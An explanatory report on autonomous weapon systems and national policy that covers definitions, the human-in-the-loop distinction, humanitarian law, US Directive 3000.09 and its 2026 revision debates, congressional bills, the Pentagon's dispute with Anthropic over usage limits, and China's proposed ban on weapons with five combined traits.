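# National positions on autonomous weapons and on delegating critical decisions to AI

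## What does it mean to let a machine decide to use force?

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. States agreed rules on one simple version, the automatic contact mine used at sea, as early as 1907. Newer ones combine sensors, software and sometimes artificial intelligence (AI), and governments have discussed in Geneva since 2014 whether to ban or restrict them. Two related questions are whether software should have any part in a decision to launch nuclear weapons, and how far it should be used to run, defend or attack the power grids, water supplies and networks that a society depends on.

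As of March 2026, international forums had no agreed definition of autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for the United States Congress. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of armed conflict, explains how they work in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). The weapon's sensors measure something in the surroundings, such as heat, shape, speed or a radar signal. The weapon compares the reading with a "target profile", a general description of a type of target, and strikes if the two match. The person who switched it on knows what type of target it should hit, but not which specific one, or exactly where or when.

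"Letting a machine decide" to use force is loose shorthand for letting a weapon find its own targets. Unlike a soldier with a rifle, who picks a target, the user of an autonomous weapon picks a description of the target, a place and a period, and the weapon finds whatever fits. The ICRC objects to calling this a decision by the machine, because a person always decides to launch the weapon and remains answerable for the attack.

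### The steps of an attack

An attack has several steps, and software can take over some of them and leave the rest to people. *JP 3-60* (2018), the US Joint Chiefs of Staff's manual on targeting, lists the steps of a fast-moving attack as find, fix, track, target and engage. The Lightning Press' *C-UAS Kill Chain (F2T2EA)* adds a sixth, assess, and gives the sequence's colloquial name, the "kill chain". Five plainer verbs describe the same sequence: find, identify, select, engage and assess.

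Suppose a brigade wants to stop the vehicles that supply enemy guns. A surveillance drone films the roads to find them, and software flags anything that moves. Software then identifies each moving object by comparing its image with a library, labelling one a military truck and another a bus. A person or a machine selects the target by deciding to attack this truck now. Engagement is the use of force itself, when a missile steers itself to the truck. Afterwards, an analyst, or a program that compares pictures from before and after the strike, assesses whether it worked.

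Software can perform all of these steps, but the ICRC's definition depends only on selection and engagement. A drone that flies itself to a battlefield and films it is not an autonomous weapon, and neither is a "fire and forget" missile that homes in on a tank an operator has chosen. The Congressional Research Service classifies such missiles as semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

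People usually describe the human role in terms of a loop. With a human in the loop, the weapon cannot attack until a person has selected or approved the target. With a human on the loop, the weapon attacks by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With the human out of the loop, nobody can select or approve the target or stop the attack once the weapon is active.

### One drone in several categories

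This section uses the example of a drone (the "example drone") that, once launched, searches an area ten kilometres by ten for vehicles that match a stored profile and attacks them without further approval from its operator. The operator can call off the attack over a radio channel, the abort link, but the enemy can jam that channel.

A human is on the loop while the link works and the operator can see enough in time to stop the attack. The drone is still an autonomous weapon. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) reports that the United States directive on such weapons includes operator-supervised ones. When the enemy jams the link, the human is out of the loop, although nobody has changed the drone or its orders. The attack then goes ahead because the drone needs no approval from the operator, who can no longer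 stop it.

With that setting reversed, the drone must send each target to the operator and wait for approval. The airframe, camera, profile and warhead are the same, but the drone is now a semi-autonomous weapon with a human in the loop. Jamming now has the opposite effect, because a drone that receives no approval must not attack. This is safer for a bus driver in the search area but much worse for the army that launched the drone. A good part of the military interest in autonomy comes from this problem, since radio links fail where the enemy is strongest.

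The categories blur when the operator chooses the target before launch. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* considers a swarm that a brigade sends against a particular formation of tanks, spotted twenty minutes earlier. That looks like a specific group selected by a person. It is less clear whether the drones may search the area for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation if it scatters before they arrive. The Pentagon has not drawn the boundary precisely, though its own examples suggest that "any armoured vehicle" would be too broad to count as a specific group. The example drone, which starts from a profile rather than particular vehicles, counts as autonomous. Under the GGE on LAWS's *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025), the draft that experts were negotiating in Geneva, setting a target's parameters likewise does not by itself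 take a system out of the autonomous category.

Whether a real product acts autonomously can also depend on its settings. According to the American company Anduril, its Altius drone can carry out a whole mission with an operator only supervising. But Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision on each target. Just Security therefore describes the Altius as a potentially autonomous weapon that forces reportedly use as a semi-autonomous one. An outsider who examined the hardware would have trouble telling which way it was being used.

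### Autonomy is older than AI

Armed forces have long used weapons that fire without a person approving each shot. Warships carry automatic guns, called close-in weapon systems, that shoot down incoming missiles. Some armoured vehicles carry active protection systems that intercept projectiles. The crew switches the system on and can intervene, but the system picks out the threat and fires. Israel's Harpy drone, which dates from the early 1990s, detects and attacks enemy radars. A landmine, which needs no computer, also fits the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon.

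A weapon can be autonomous without AI. The ICRC notes that air-defence systems generally run on simple, rule-based software. Conversely, the ICRC's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in armed conflict* points out that an armed robot may use machine learning only to navigate or to watch, while people control the targeting. AI matters because it may allow autonomous weapons to be used outside the narrow settings in which they have worked so far. A rule such as "fire at anything this fast on a course towards the ship" works well at sea but can't distinguish an army lorry from a farmer's on a crowded road. Machine learning might make that distinction possible, but the software's behaviour is harder to predict and explain.

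The long record of defensive systems is therefore weaker evidence for the example drone than it may seem. According to the ICRC, armed forces typically use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where civilians are absent. Many of these weapons stay in one place, and operators supervise almost all of them in real time. Mines are the main exception, and the harm they did led states to restrict them and then to adopt a ban on those that people set off. The example drone moves, searches a hundred square kilometres of land for vehicles, and may lose its supervisor halfway through its mission.

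### When the software only advises

A decision-support system is software that proposes targets or courses of action to a person, who formally decides. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, divide targeting into four phases: setting goals, drawing up target lists, executing the mission and assessing the result. Autonomous weapons are used only in the third phase, while decision-support systems can be used in all four, although their use in setting goals is still mostly aspirational. These systems may describe a situation, predict what the enemy will do or recommend whom to strike.

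The example drone's recognition software could instead sit in a headquarters, where it shows a vehicle on a screen, an officer clicks to confirm, and a separate missile destroys the vehicle. The software may be identical and the click may take only a moment, but in the ICRC's view this is not an autonomous weapon, because a human decides on the attack. The law of armed conflict places duties on people, and the officer who confirms is deciding to attack a known object at a known time, so the officer must meet the duties attached to that decision, including checking the target. With the autonomous drone, the last human judgment comes at activation, before anyone knows which vehicle it will strike. A false identification by the drone can also lead directly to an explosion, whereas one on the screen does harm only if the officer acts on it.

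Officers may well accept a machine's recommendation without checking it enough. Blanchard and Bruun warn that this tendency, called automation bias, can turn the human into a "passive approver". The ICRC's definition sets no minimum for how long or how carefully the person must check. So the legal line is real, but it is a poor measure of how much thought a person gives the decision. An officer who clicks through a long list of recommendations may exercise less judgment than a captain who thinks hard about when to switch on a ship's automatic gun.

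A single machine can also move between categories, depending on the mode it is in. The American Patriot air-defence missile has a manual mode, in which the operator must order the engagement, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system fires by itself. Blanchard and Bruun conclude from such cases that the categories should depend on how people use a system as well as what it is.

### Three rules of war

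International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict, already applies to autonomous weapons. Most of the argument relies on three of its rules.

Distinction requires the parties to tell combatants from civilians, and military objectives from civilian objects, and to attack only combatants and military objectives. Whether the example drone can do this depends heavily on its stored profile. A tank is a military objective by its nature, but a civilian lorry that an army has borrowed to carry soldiers is one only while the army uses it that way, and a camera cannot reliably detect the change. The ICRC sees a high risk that, if the profile describes such lorries, similar ones carrying fleeing civilians will trigger a strike. Activating the drone where its user could reasonably expect this to happen would be an indiscriminate attack, which is unlawful.

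Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. An attack on a tank could be proportionate in an empty field but disproportionate beside a block of flats. The drone's user does not know at launch where the tank will be, and the military value of destroying it may also change before the strike.

The rules on precautions in attack require attackers to do everything feasible to verify the target, limit civilian harm, and cancel or suspend an attack that turns out to be unlawful. The abort link lets operators cancel or suspend an attack, but they cannot do so once the enemy has jammed it. The ICRC argues that commanders may be obliged to choose a weapon that allows intervention when using one is feasible.

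The ICRC concludes from these rules that, before activating the weapon, the user must judge the lawfulness of every strike it might make over the whole area and period. This rests partly on the ICRC's view that an attack begins when a person activates the weapon, and it acknowledges that others define an attack differently. It is also campaigning for a treaty, and it concedes that states disagree about which limits follow from existing law. The United States argued in a 2018 paper, summarised by the Congressional Research Service, that automated targeting can strike military objectives more accurately and with less risk to civilians. Both claims could be true of the example drone, since it might recognise tanks better than a tired gunner does, but its user would still not know who was standing next to the tanks.

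### A treaty that works by consensus

The main forum for this dispute is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that bans or restricts weapons whose effects are excessively cruel or indiscriminate. Its protocols set out the detailed rules, each covering a kind of weapon, such as mines, incendiary weapons or blinding lasers. Supporters of a binding agreement on autonomous weapons hope to add another protocol.

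The 128 parties decide by consensus, so even one government can block what nearly all the others want. They set up a Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons in 2016. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the group's later mandate was to formulate the elements of an instrument "by consensus" and "without prejudging its nature", which left open whether the instrument would be binding.

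In October 2026, 163 states in the First Committee of the United Nations General Assembly, where a majority is enough, backed a call to negotiate an instrument. In November the CCW's review conference, which needs consensus, could agree only to give the experts two more years and left the legal form open, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The argument for consensus is that rules on a weapon achieve little without the states that build it. But states that lose patience can negotiate elsewhere, as they did over landmines. Most states found the CCW's tightened 1996 landmine rules too weak, and in 1997 they adopted a separate treaty that bans anti-personnel mines outright.

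### Conventional attack, nuclear use and infrastructure

The CCW deals with conventional weapons, and governments treat other decisions, such as nuclear use, differently. In a conventional attack like the example drone's, the dispute is over how much human judgment each use of force needs. The decision to use nuclear weapons is a single one that a leader may never have to make and could not undo. Software can influence that decision through warnings and advice long before anyone proposes letting a machine launch the weapons.

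The definitions fit critical infrastructure least well. The same kind of software may balance a power grid, shut out an intruder or disable an enemy's grid, and it is not a weapon in the first two roles. The Congressional Research Service notes that the United States directive on autonomous weapons excludes cyberspace capabilities. The law of armed conflict still applies to a wartime attack on a power station, whether a person or a machine carries it out. When weighing proportionality, the attacker must count foreseeable indirect harm, such as a hospital losing electricity, as well as direct harm to people at the plant.

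## What does United States policy allow?

United States policy neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a human in the loop. The main policy document is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, an internal order on how the American armed forces design, test, approve and use weapons with autonomous functions. Deputy Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter issued the first version in November 2012, and Kathleen Hicks, who later held the same post, approved its replacement in January 2023. The Congressional Research Service corrects two claims often made in press reports, that the directive bans autonomous weapons and that it requires a person to control the weapon by hand.

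The directive is a department order, not a law, so the department can rewrite it without a vote in Congress. In June 2026, President Trump told the department to rewrite it.

### Definitions that depend on the operator

The directive classifies weapons by what the operator does, regardless of how advanced the software is. An autonomous weapon counts as operator-supervised if an operator watches it and its design lets the operator stop an attack before it does unacceptable damage.

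The software of a semi-autonomous weapon may find and track possible targets, rank the selected ones, time the shot and steer the missile, as long as the operator chooses the targets. An operator who selects a group of targets has to pick a discrete group, such as a particular flight of aircraft, because a category like "every tank of this model" is too general.

### A standard without a minimum

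The directive's central rule is that weapons must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not specify which level is appropriate. In an August 2018 paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service, the US government called "appropriate" a flexible term and said the right level could differ between weapons, kinds of warfare, and even functions of a single weapon.

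The Congressional Research Service explains the required judgment as broader human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, including deciding that the use will comply with the law of war. It does not mean manual control, so a commander can exercise all of the required judgment before launch. For example, a captain who switches on an automatic gun because missiles are approaching has decided when, where and why to use it, without approving any of the individual shots.

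This flexibility has a reasonable justification. A rule that a person must approve every shot would make the gun useless against a missile seconds away, though it might work for a drone that hunts lorries. But a breach is hard to prove when the standard sets no minimum. If an officer launched a hundred drones after a minute's thought, an investigator could not use the directive to show that a minute was too short. Many other governments prefer "meaningful human control", a stricter standard under which a person must understand and be able to limit each use of force.

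The testing requirements are more concrete. The armed forces must show that the weapon works as expected in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts and takes countermeasures. The weapon must complete its attacks within the time, area and other limits that the commander intended, and if it can't, it must break off or get further input from the operator. Its controls must be easy for trained operators to understand, show the weapon's status, and provide clear steps for switching functions on and off. Testers must also look for unanticipated behaviour, and after later changes to the system they must check that its safety features still work. According to the Congressional Research Service, those changes include ones that come from machine learning, so a weapon that had learned new behaviour would have to be tested again.

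All this is meant to reduce "unintended engagements", which are attacks on people or objects that commanders did not mean to target, including civilian harm beyond what the law and their orders allow. The directive defines minimising failures as reducing such attacks to an acceptable level, which need not be zero, while still achieving the mission. Officials decide what level is acceptable for each weapon.

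### Who has to approve a weapon

Every new weapon goes through the Pentagon's ordinary purchasing rules and a legal review. For most autonomous weapons, the directive also requires three senior officials to review and approve the weapon before formal development and again before fielding (issuing it to forces for operational use). The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second most senior military officer, take part both times. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering before formal development and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment before fielding.

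At the first review, the officials verify that the weapon's design allows for human judgment, that attacks will stay within the intended time and place, and that the designers have accounted for risks to people and things that are not targets. They also require a testing plan and a preliminary legal review. By the second review, testers must have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions, including what an enemy might do to it, and shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. Training and instructions must be ready, and lawyers must have finished their review. If the armed forces later make substantial changes to the weapon's algorithms, missions, targets or surroundings, and it no longer fits what the officials approved, it needs both reviews again.

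Four groups of weapons skip the senior reviews:

- semi-autonomous weapons that have no mode in which they are meant to act autonomously;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases with people in them, or ships and vehicles with people aboard, against sudden or massed attacks, and that select only objects as targets;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed drones and other uncrewed craft, again by selecting only objects;
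- autonomous weapons that use force against objects without killing and without physical impact.

These weapons must still meet the standard on human judgment, and the armed forces must still test them. The directive does not apply to mines, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers by hand, unarmed vehicles or cyberspace capabilities. Because it also excludes systems that are not weapons, software that a headquarters uses to recommend targets appears to fall outside it, even if officers approve nearly everything the software proposes.

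In cases of urgent military need, any of the four officials who conduct the senior reviews may ask the deputy secretary of defence to waive them. A waiver removes the reviews and their associated checks, but the general duties to test the weapon and to allow for human judgment still apply. The directive does not define urgent need or set a time limit on waivers.

Congress has responded to this discretion by requiring information, without giving itself a veto. The Congressional Research Service lists three laws that do this. The defence act for fiscal 2024 requires the secretary of defence to notify the defence committees of any change to the directive within 30 days and to explain it. The 2025 act requires a yearly report, until the end of 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The 2026 act requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of any waiver.

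### Three weapons under the directive

A warship's automatic gun is an autonomous weapon under the directive, but it is exempt from the senior reviews. It qualifies because the crew supervises it, it shoots at objects rather than people, and it defends a ship with people aboard against attacks that leave no time to approve each shot. The navy must still test the gun and train its operators. The exemption covers only this use, so a commander who wanted the gun to pick out people on a beach as targets would first need specific approval.

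A missile that flies to a tank chosen by an operator is semi-autonomous and also exempt from the senior reviews. Some missiles lock on only after launch, when the sensor begins to look at the place where the tank should be. The directive still classes them as semi-autonomous if the crew follows procedures that maximize the chance that the sensor will see only the chosen target. Such a missile would still be semi-autonomous even if it hit a bus that drove into view. The directive does not apply if the operator instead guides the missile by laser all the way to the target.

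The example drone, which attacks any vehicle that matches its stored profile, is autonomous too. Its operator can call off an attack while the abort link works, but the drone still needs review, because the exemptions for supervised weapons cover only defence and this drone searches for targets to attack. The three officials would have to approve it before development and again before fielding, unless the deputy secretary waived the reviews.

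The reviewers could well approve the drone. The operator would exercise judgment by choosing the profile, the area and the period, and the directive doesn't require a person to approve the attack on a particular lorry. The reviewers would need evidence that the drone stays inside its search area and that its design accounts for the risk to buses. They would also have to consider jamming, which the directive lists among the causes of failure. The directive requires a weapon to stop attacking, or request input, when it can't keep to the limits its commander intended. Losing its link doesn't by itself require it to stop, because the commander may have intended it to carry on alone.

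Suppose the manufacturer also offers the setting in which the drone waits for approval of each target. A drone with both modes needs the senior reviews. If the army buys it solely for use with approval of each target, and intends no autonomous mode, it counts as semi-autonomous and does not need them. The safeguard against autonomous use is then the rule that commanders may not use or modify a weapon in a way that falls outside its exemption without specific approval. Enforcement of that rule depends on the chain of command.

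### "Any lawful use" and the dispute with Anthropic

Companies that sell AI models commonly restrict how customers may use them, and in early 2026 these restrictions became a second subject of dispute. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* for the Arms Control Association, reports that on 9 January the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered a new policy under which suppliers must allow the Pentagon "any lawful use" of their models. Liang takes the order to imply that the department would also reassess its own earlier restraints.

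American law does not prohibit autonomous weapons, so a supplier that accepts the phrase can no longer exclude them by contract. The phrase also sets the law as the limit, and the directive is only policy. If the department relaxed the directive, more uses would be open to it under such a contract, even though the wording had not changed.

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, rejected contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against using them in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon responded in February and March with coercive measures that Liang calls unprecedented.

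The disagreement was about who sets the limits. Supporters of the Pentagon's rule can argue that elected governments and their commanders answer for the use of force, and that an army cannot plan around conditions that differ from one supplier to the next. The case against it is that the developer may know better than the customer where a model fails, and that a company is normally free to decide what it sells. The directive does not settle the matter. It requires the Pentagon to test a weapon that contains an AI model, whoever made the model, but gives suppliers no role in deciding whether the weapon is acceptable. The dispute was about permission and is not evidence that the Pentagon had put a commercial model into an autonomous weapon.

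### The targeting doctrine of April 2026

In April the military revised its doctrine on joint targeting, the manual that describes how the armed forces choose what to attack. It did not announce the change, and the 2018 edition is still the only one available to the public. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg News report from June, describes the new text, which Bloomberg's reporters had seen.

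A new chapter on the future of targeting describes current practice as human in the loop, with a person initiating each action, and predicts a move to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of future wars and the progress of adversaries may require completely autonomous systems. The doctrine says that AI-enhanced decisions raise serious moral and legal dilemmas and that unambiguous ethical guidelines are necessary, but it does not provide those guidelines. A Joint Staff spokesperson told Bloomberg that the revision resulted from a process lasting several years, and pointed to the AI chapter and new material on limiting civilian harm.

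Asked about the doctrine, a Pentagon official said that the department ensures a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

The two texts can be reconciled, because the official was describing the present and the doctrine's chapter is about the future. But the official's statement covers only "critical" decisions, which it doesn't define, and only AI technologies, which leaves out automatic guns that run on simple rules. It also describes only current practice. The directive doesn't require the Pentagon to keep a human in the loop, so the Pentagon could stop doing so without violating the directive.

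Since 2012, the directive has allowed weapons that initiate attacks while a person monitors them, known as weapons with a human on the loop, if they pass its reviews. The doctrine therefore gives no new permission. In April, the military changed how it says it expects to fight. This may matter most for decision-support software, because targeting doctrine covers the whole process of finding and choosing targets, while the directive covers only weapons.

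### The order to rewrite the directive

On 5 June President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11) on the use of AI in national security. Among other things, it ordered the Pentagon to rewrite Directive 3000.09. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) of Arizona wrote in a letter to Hegseth a week later that the Pentagon had 90 days to do so. He quoted the memorandum's aim of removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and a passage on adapting commercial and open-source AI.

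The ninety days from 5 June ended on 3 September, and no revised directive appears to have been published by early December. As far as the public record shows, the January 2023 text remains in force. An unpublished revision is conceivable, since the military had just changed its targeting doctrine without telling the public, and the law requires notice of changes to the directive only to the defence committees. Just Security argued in July that the directive's definitions needed an update but not an overhaul, which is a smaller change than the memorandum's language suggests.

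The case for speed combines two arguments that support different conclusions. The first is about how fast a weapon acts. According to the new targeting doctrine, AI will shorten the time between detecting a target and firing at it and raise the pace of operations, and a force that waits for human approval may lose to one that doesn't. This argument is strongest for defence against a salvo of missiles, which the directive already exempts from senior review. It is weaker for the example drone, because an operator usually has a minute to look at a lorry on a road. The better argument for the drone is that jamming may cut it off from its operator.

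The other argument is about how fast the Pentagon can field new weapons. Cheap drones and their software change quickly, and a design that has to pass two reviews by three senior officials may be out of date when it arrives. American officials have also said that competitors may compel the United States to build lethal autonomous weapons. This is the argument behind NSPM-11, and it does not follow from the first one, because a weapon that reacts in a tenth of a second can still have spent two years in testing. It is also not clear that the reviews cause the delay, since the deputy secretary can already waive them when the need is urgent. Outsiders can hardly judge, because officials have not publicly confirmed whether the United States is developing lethal autonomous weapons.

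In his letter, Gallego objects to haste, not to autonomous weapons as such. He calls the existing directive the core policy for ensuring that these weapons work as intended, stay within a defined area, can be stopped and resist manipulation by an enemy. If the Pentagon cuts testing or weakens human judgment to field weapons sooner, he expects more friendly fire against American troops and more harm to allied soldiers and local civilians. In his view, the ninety-day timeframe raises serious doubt that anyone had analysed these risks.

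His most distinctive argument is that autonomous weapons could endanger American access to foreign bases. American forces operate around the world because other governments let them use airfields, ports and airspace. If an autonomous weapon killed civilians in a host country, that country's government might withdraw permission. An enemy might therefore try to cause such an accident by deceiving a weapon that the Pentagon had rushed into service without making it robust.

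The letter gives no example of an adversary attempting this, and in one of its six questions Gallego asked whether the Pentagon has assessed the possibility. The reasoning is still plausible, because the directive lists spoofing and decoys among the causes of failure, so the department accepts that enemies may try to mislead its weapons. Gallego also asked whether allies are briefed about autonomous weapons on their territory, and whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, the Pentagon body working on such weapons, has staff assigned to limiting civilian harm. He requested answers by 26 June.

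His objections are compatible with a faster process. A new directive could reduce the paperwork but keep the tests, or allow faster review for small changes to an approved drone than for entirely new designs. Whether a revision would speed up the process safely would depend on which steps it removed, and the published aims of NSPM-11 do not specify them.

### What Congress tried to add

Members of Congress wrote several competing bills in the weeks around NSPM-11. On 4 June Senator Mark Kelly introduced the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, which would set requirements for human judgment in the use of force by autonomous weapons. Jack Reed and Chris Coons, senior Democrats on the Senate's defence committees, introduced another bill on 8 June. The Republican majority on the Senate Armed Services Committee included most of the Reed-Coons text and substantial parts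 of Kelly's in its draft of the annual defence bill. Liang attributes the bills to unease about the administration's changes to Pentagon AI policy.

The Senate draft repeats the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and adds that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force. It goes further than the directive by listing what a system needs. Human operators must be able to supervise the system and to intervene or end an attack. The system must have a fail-safe mechanism that enables manual control, give its controllers adequate data, and record the data and logic behind its choice of targets.

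The directive lets officials approve a weapon that nobody can stop after launch, but the Senate's list would require some means of human intervention in every covered system, which comes close to requiring a human on the loop. The example drone's abort link would meet this requirement when the enemy isn't jamming it. Whether the drone would also have to stop when the link is jammed depends on how the Pentagon and its lawyers read "fail-safe". The records would also let an investigator find out why the drone mistook a bus for a lorry.

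The draft would also write the senior reviews into law, so that a defence secretary could no longer abolish them by signing a new directive. It would create a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The Pentagon's operational testing office would check that systems work in realistic conditions, but it might struggle to do so properly because the administration's budget request for the year would cut its funds by two thirds.

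Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) describes the measure as essentially a ban on using AI and autonomous technology to launch nuclear weapons or to apply lethal force without appropriate levels of human judgment. The measure would also forbid using such technology to monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the United States. "Ban" is too strong a word for the rule on conventional weapons, because the draft does not quantify the level of judgment it requires for lethal force. The committee wanted firmer rules, but it also wanted more of these weapons. Liang notes that the draft largely endorses the Pentagon's adoption of lethal autonomous weapons and urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology.

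The House of Representatives' bill instructs the Pentagon to update its directive and consider many of the same issues, but it gives less detail and defers more to the department. In practice the Pentagon would still write its own rules. The bill also includes a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities across the department, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*.

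The House passed its version on 22 July, largely along party lines. The Senate committee had approved its draft in June by 18 votes to 9, as Inside Unmanned Systems' *Senate Panel Would Authorize New Four-Star Command for Autonomous Systems* reports. But a motion to begin debate in the full Senate failed on 14 July by 50 votes to 46, short of the 60 it needed. Democrats voted against it, and their leader, Chuck Schumer, cited military action against Iran and the overall level of spending, so the vote is a poor measure of support for the rules on autonomous weapons.

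In late November the leaders of the two armed services committees were still negotiating a joint version, according to Defense Daily's *Defense Watch*. They had until January, when any bill that had not passed would lapse and Democrats, who had won both chambers in the November elections, would take control. The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called the bill's future uncertain and politically complicated, mainly because of disputes over money and Iran. The Pentagon was meanwhile seeking legislation for a new Autonomous Warfare Command, which it wants in initial operation by October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

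In early December neither chamber's rules on autonomous weapons had become law. If the negotiators adopt the Senate's text, future defence secretaries will have to follow its rules on senior reviews and means of intervention. If they adopt the House's text, or if the bill fails, the Pentagon will continue to decide how much human judgment is appropriate. It now does so under a directive that the president has ordered it to replace.

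## What would China ban, and what would it keep?

China supports a ban on some lethal autonomous weapons, an idea the United States and Russia have both rejected. But the ban would cover only weapons that have five traits at once, and few armed forces would want one. China would allow the rest under "human control", and each country would decide what that requires.

Gerald Mako notes in the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026) that China has set out its views mainly in statements to the UN Group of Governmental Experts in Geneva, and that it discloses very little about how it reviews new weapons. Outsiders therefore have to rely on diplomatic papers. These are weaker evidence of what Chinese commanders may do than a public document like the American Directive 3000.09, which specifies which officials must approve a drone.

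### How the position developed

In December 2016 China told the other CCW parties that it supported a binding protocol on the use of lethal autonomous weapons. Its model was the convention's protocol on blinding lasers, which outlawed a weapon before armies used it widely. As Kania (2018) points out in *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, China's next paper, in April 2018, did not repeat that support. In it, China asked only for "full consideration" of how general legal norms apply, and listed the five traits. But a few days later, on 13 April, the Chinese delegation announced that it wanted to negotiate a protocol banning the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons.

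The delegation stressed that the ban would cover only the use of the weapons, so a state could develop, build and store them without breaking it. Inspectors would have little to look for in peacetime, and a government that abandoned the treaty in a war would have the weapons ready.

In December 2021, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs followed with a broader statement, the *Position Paper of the People’s Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications*. It called on all countries, "especially major countries", to develop military AI prudently and not to seek absolute military advantage. It said that weapons must be under human control and that countries must try to ensure that people can suspend them at any time. It also said that people should bear final responsibility, and that countries should not use technologies prematurely when the consequences could be serious.

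The most detailed text is China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), which the expert group received that summer. It divides autonomous weapons into "unacceptable" ones, which states should prohibit, and "acceptable" ones, which they should regulate. Most governments in the group already favoured some version of this two-tier approach, but they disagreed about which weapons belonged in each tier, and China's division was unusual.

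### Five traits that must occur together

Under the 2022 paper, an unacceptable weapon has these characteristics:

- lethality: it carries a payload sufficient to kill;
- autonomy: no human intervenes in or controls it during the entire task;
- impossibility of termination: once it has started, nobody can stop it;
- indiscriminate killing: it kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets;
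- evolution: it learns by itself from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what people expected.

The paper introduces the list as "not limited to" these traits, which might suggest that others could count too, but the next paragraph more clearly proposes a legal ban on weapons with all five. Canada raised the point in Geneva in July 2022 because it worried that the emphasis on lethality would leave non-lethal weapons unregulated. China replied that nobody could single out one trait and that all five must be taken together, according to *Potential convergence confronts persistent obstinance at the GGE on autonomous weapons* (Acheson, 2022).

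The example drone, which hunts for vehicles that match a stored profile, is lethal and attacks without its operator's approval. But it falls outside the ban as long as its abort link works, because termination is then possible, regardless of how well the drone tells lorries from buses. Kania noted in 2018 that a failsafe for shutting down a malfunctioning weapon would take that weapon out of China's definition.

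If the manufacturer removed the link, nobody could stop the drone after launch or control it during its search. The ban would still not cover it, because it attacks only vehicles that fit the profile and its software does not change in flight. The ban would apply only if the drone also attacked indiscriminately and taught itself abilities its makers had not expected.

An army has little use for such a weapon, because it might kill the army's own soldiers and could not be recalled. The rule of distinction already forbids indiscriminate attacks, so a treaty on these lines would add little to existing law. It would, however, name a type of weapon, so lawyers would not have to argue about whether each attack was legal.

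Chinese delegates interviewed for research excerpted in *China's position on autonomous weapons* did not regard the definition as narrow, because they thought technology was advancing fast enough to make such weapons a real prospect. The blinding-laser protocol is a fair precedent for banning a weapon early. The 2022 paper also invited more specific criteria for autonomy and evolution, so China did not present the list as finished. But the main objection is to the word "all", which limits the ban to weapons with every characteristic on the list. A ban on any lethal weapon that nobody can stop would be just as forward-looking and would cover far more.

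### The gap between the two categories

China's description of an acceptable weapon is stricter than its ban suggests. Such a weapon may be highly autonomous, but it must always be under human control, people must be able to suspend it at any time, and it must comply with the rules of distinction, proportionality and precaution.

The example drone meets the condition on suspension only until the enemy jams its link. After that, it is no longer acceptable in China's sense, but it is not unacceptable either, because it lacks at least two of the five traits. The 2022 paper has no category for it or for many of the weapons that worry other governments.

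China's position looks strict or permissive depending on which half of the paper one treats as the rule. If states may use only the weapons the paper calls acceptable, China is asking for more than the United States does, because the American directive lets officials approve a weapon that nobody can stop after launch. If states may use anything outside the ban, China is asking for very little. Mako reads the paper the permissive way, so that a weapon lacking just one of the traits may be autonomous as long as humans have some "appropriate" involvement.

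In the paper, China also proposes limiting the talks to platforms with a lethal payload, which would exclude drones that only gather intelligence, however autonomous they are. It asks the experts to distinguish automatic weapons from autonomous ones, defensive weapons from offensive ones, and weapons aimed at equipment from those aimed at people. These distinctions are sensible, and the American directive uses some of them. But China did not propose different rules for each group, so it is unclear from the paper whether a ship's automatic gun would face lighter regulation than a drone that hunts lorries.

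### How much human involvement is "appropriate"?

China's papers of 2021 and 2022 call for "human control" and for "necessary human-machine interaction" throughout a weapon's life, but do not specify how much of either is enough. They do not use the word "appropriate", which Mako attributes to China.

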